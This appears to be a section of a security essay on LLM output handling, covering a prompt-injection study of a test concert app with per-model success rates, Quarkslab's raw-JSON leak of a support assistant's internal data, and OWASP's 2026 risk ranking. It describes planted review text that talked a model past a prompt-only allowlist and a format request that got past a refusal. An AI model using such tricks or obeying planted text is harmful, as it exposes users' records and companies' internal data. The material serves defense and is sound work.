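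A pattern check would have passed the order numbers because they were real, but looking up who owned each order would have stopped the leak. That lookup has to run before the order record reaches the model, because a later filter for email addresses would also block customers who ask about their own orders. The reported Instagram takeovers had a similar cause, since a correctly formatted email address can still belong to a thief.

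In cases like these, it is clear which check would have stopped the attack as carried out. It is much harder to say how often such checks prevent harm, because incident reports have no comparison group. Suppose 80 of 100 breached applications had inserted model output into web pages without escaping it. To treat this as evidence that escaping helps, we would need to know that fewer than 80% of similar unbreached applications did the same, and incident reports don't include that figure. Even when a check blocks one attack, the attacker may try another route.

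### An allowlist written in a prompt

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested one of their eight attack types on TicketOracle, an application they built to answer questions about concerts. Its model has a single tool, which fetches any web address. The tool runs on a server that also hosts administrative pages outsiders can't open. Because the tool can open those pages, an attacker only has to get the model to request one.

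Four direct attacks used chat requests to probe for other services on the server, fetch users' personal data, delete records, and trigger an action that returned no reply. Each attack was run ten times on each model. A fifth attack used a planted concert review, which the model read when an honest user asked about the event.

The system prompt in a second version of TicketOracle listed the permitted addresses and included an instruction to refuse all others. The last column shows the results of the planted review against that version.

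| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded, no restrictions | Planted reviews that succeeded, allowlist in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

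The application was equally unsafe in every row of the middle column. A developer who tested it only with Opus 4.6 would have found nothing wrong and could later have exposed every user record by switching to a cheaper model. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't try to improve their prompts against the models that refused.

The allowlist in the prompt stopped all the direct attacks, but the planted review succeeded against Llama in all ten trials by claiming that someone had added the administrative page to the list. Without the restrictions, it had succeeded in six of ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the restrictions amplified the attack. That is doubtful, because they had also added text to the review for the version with restrictions, and all ten trials took place in one conversation, where an early success could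 make later ones more likely. The ten successes still show that planted text can get a model to violate an allowlist that exists only as an instruction.

Code that enforced the same list would not have taken the review as input. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event identifier, which the application validates and then uses to build the address. They didn't run this version, but if the code accepts only identifiers of real concerts, no identifier it accepts will lead to the administrative pages.

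The researchers also looked at Guardrails AI, a toolkit of ready-made validators for model input and output. Most of its validators did not directly apply to their attacks. The exception was an SQL validator, which they think can help against harmful queries. They looked only at what the toolkit covers and did not test how well its validators work. The gap may matter little to developers who already use a web framework's escaping and a database's permissions, which handle several of the same attacks, but it matters more to those who assume the toolkit takes care of output handling.

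### An assistant that leaked its data as JSON

The security company Quarkslab found another restriction that existed only in a prompt when it tested a client's customer-support assistant that was not yet in production (El Yadini, 2026, *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*). The assistant refused questions about its own workings. Quarkslab asked for such information in many different ways, and its first 129 attempts failed.

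The testers then stopped asking for information and asked only for raw JSON instead of prose. The second such attempt worked. Over the rest of the test, the assistant revealed its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff, but it never revealed its system prompt.

According to El Yadini, the restriction applied to the question, and nothing checked the answer. Quarkslab built a mock assistant for an invented health insurer, using GPT-4.1 mini, to show how the attack works without exposing the client. The mock assistant's server returns whatever the model writes. This setup is simpler than the real one, so it can't show how often the attack would work elsewhere. El Yadini doesn't blame LangChain, the framework behind the assistant, and concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

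A format check would be a poor filter for internal data, since a free-text message field can hold that data. A useful filter would have to recognize the data itself. Code can easily find exact tool names and document identifiers, but it can't reliably find a staff procedure that the model has reworded.

"Only" is also too strong where the application can keep the data away from the model. For example, the model that writes the reply rarely needs the safety classifier's output, so the application can prevent a leak by withholding it. But the model may be unable to answer customers without the staff procedures. In that case, the company can filter the replies or write the procedures on the assumption that customers will eventually read them.

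### OWASP's 2026 ranking

Practitioners seem to worry less about output handling than they used to. OWASP ranked it second in its 2023–24 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, under the name insecure output handling (*LLM02*). It ranked fifth in the 2025 list and tenth in the list published in August 2026.

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 |
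| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data or platforms from outside suppliers are compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or with the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up excessive computing costs | 10 |
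| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but believable output influences a person or a program | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The system prompt or other hidden text leaks | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search system that finds documents for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output reaches another component without proper checks | 5 |

Earlier versions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied only on practitioners' judgment, but the 2026 version also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes received three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

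Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the list based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

That may well be true, but the count could also be low because attackers rarely use the technique outside research, or because databases file incidents under the fault that did the damage. The DeepSeek attack, for instance, began with a prompt injection and succeeded through improper output handling, so it could be filed under either.

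Neither the vote nor the incident count measures how well validators work. The vote records what practitioners think deserves attention, and the incident count depends on how many applications exist, how often people attack them and who reports the results. Suppose one company's validator stops 99 of 100 attacks, while another company has no validator and is never attacked. The first company would add one incident to the database and the second would add none, so the validator would look harmful because the 99 blocked attacks are not publicly recorded.

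Improper output handling fell in OWASP's ranking, but that doesn't show developers have solved it, because the ranking is relative. All five risks that ranked below it in 2025 now rank above it, and Invicti attributes the drop to the growing urgency of other risks. OWASP even widened the category to explicitly include terminals and programs that automatically load images or other resources named in model output.

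Misinformation showed the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the top in the incident data but near the bottom among practitioners. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes this to model output now driving tool calls and decisions, so that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action. This fits the experiments without an attacker, where most errors that remained after schema enforcement were valid objects with wrong values. The gap also suggests that some teams put too little effort into lookups and other checks for ordinary mistakes, compared with their effort against attacks.

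A developer who used the ranking to decide what to build could easily undervalue output checks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's main advice against prompt injection is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output may reach. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the list's founder, recommending "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Escaping, ownership lookups and link allowlists are controls of this kind, so they are part of the recommended defense against the top-ranked risk, even though the category that covers most of them ranks last.
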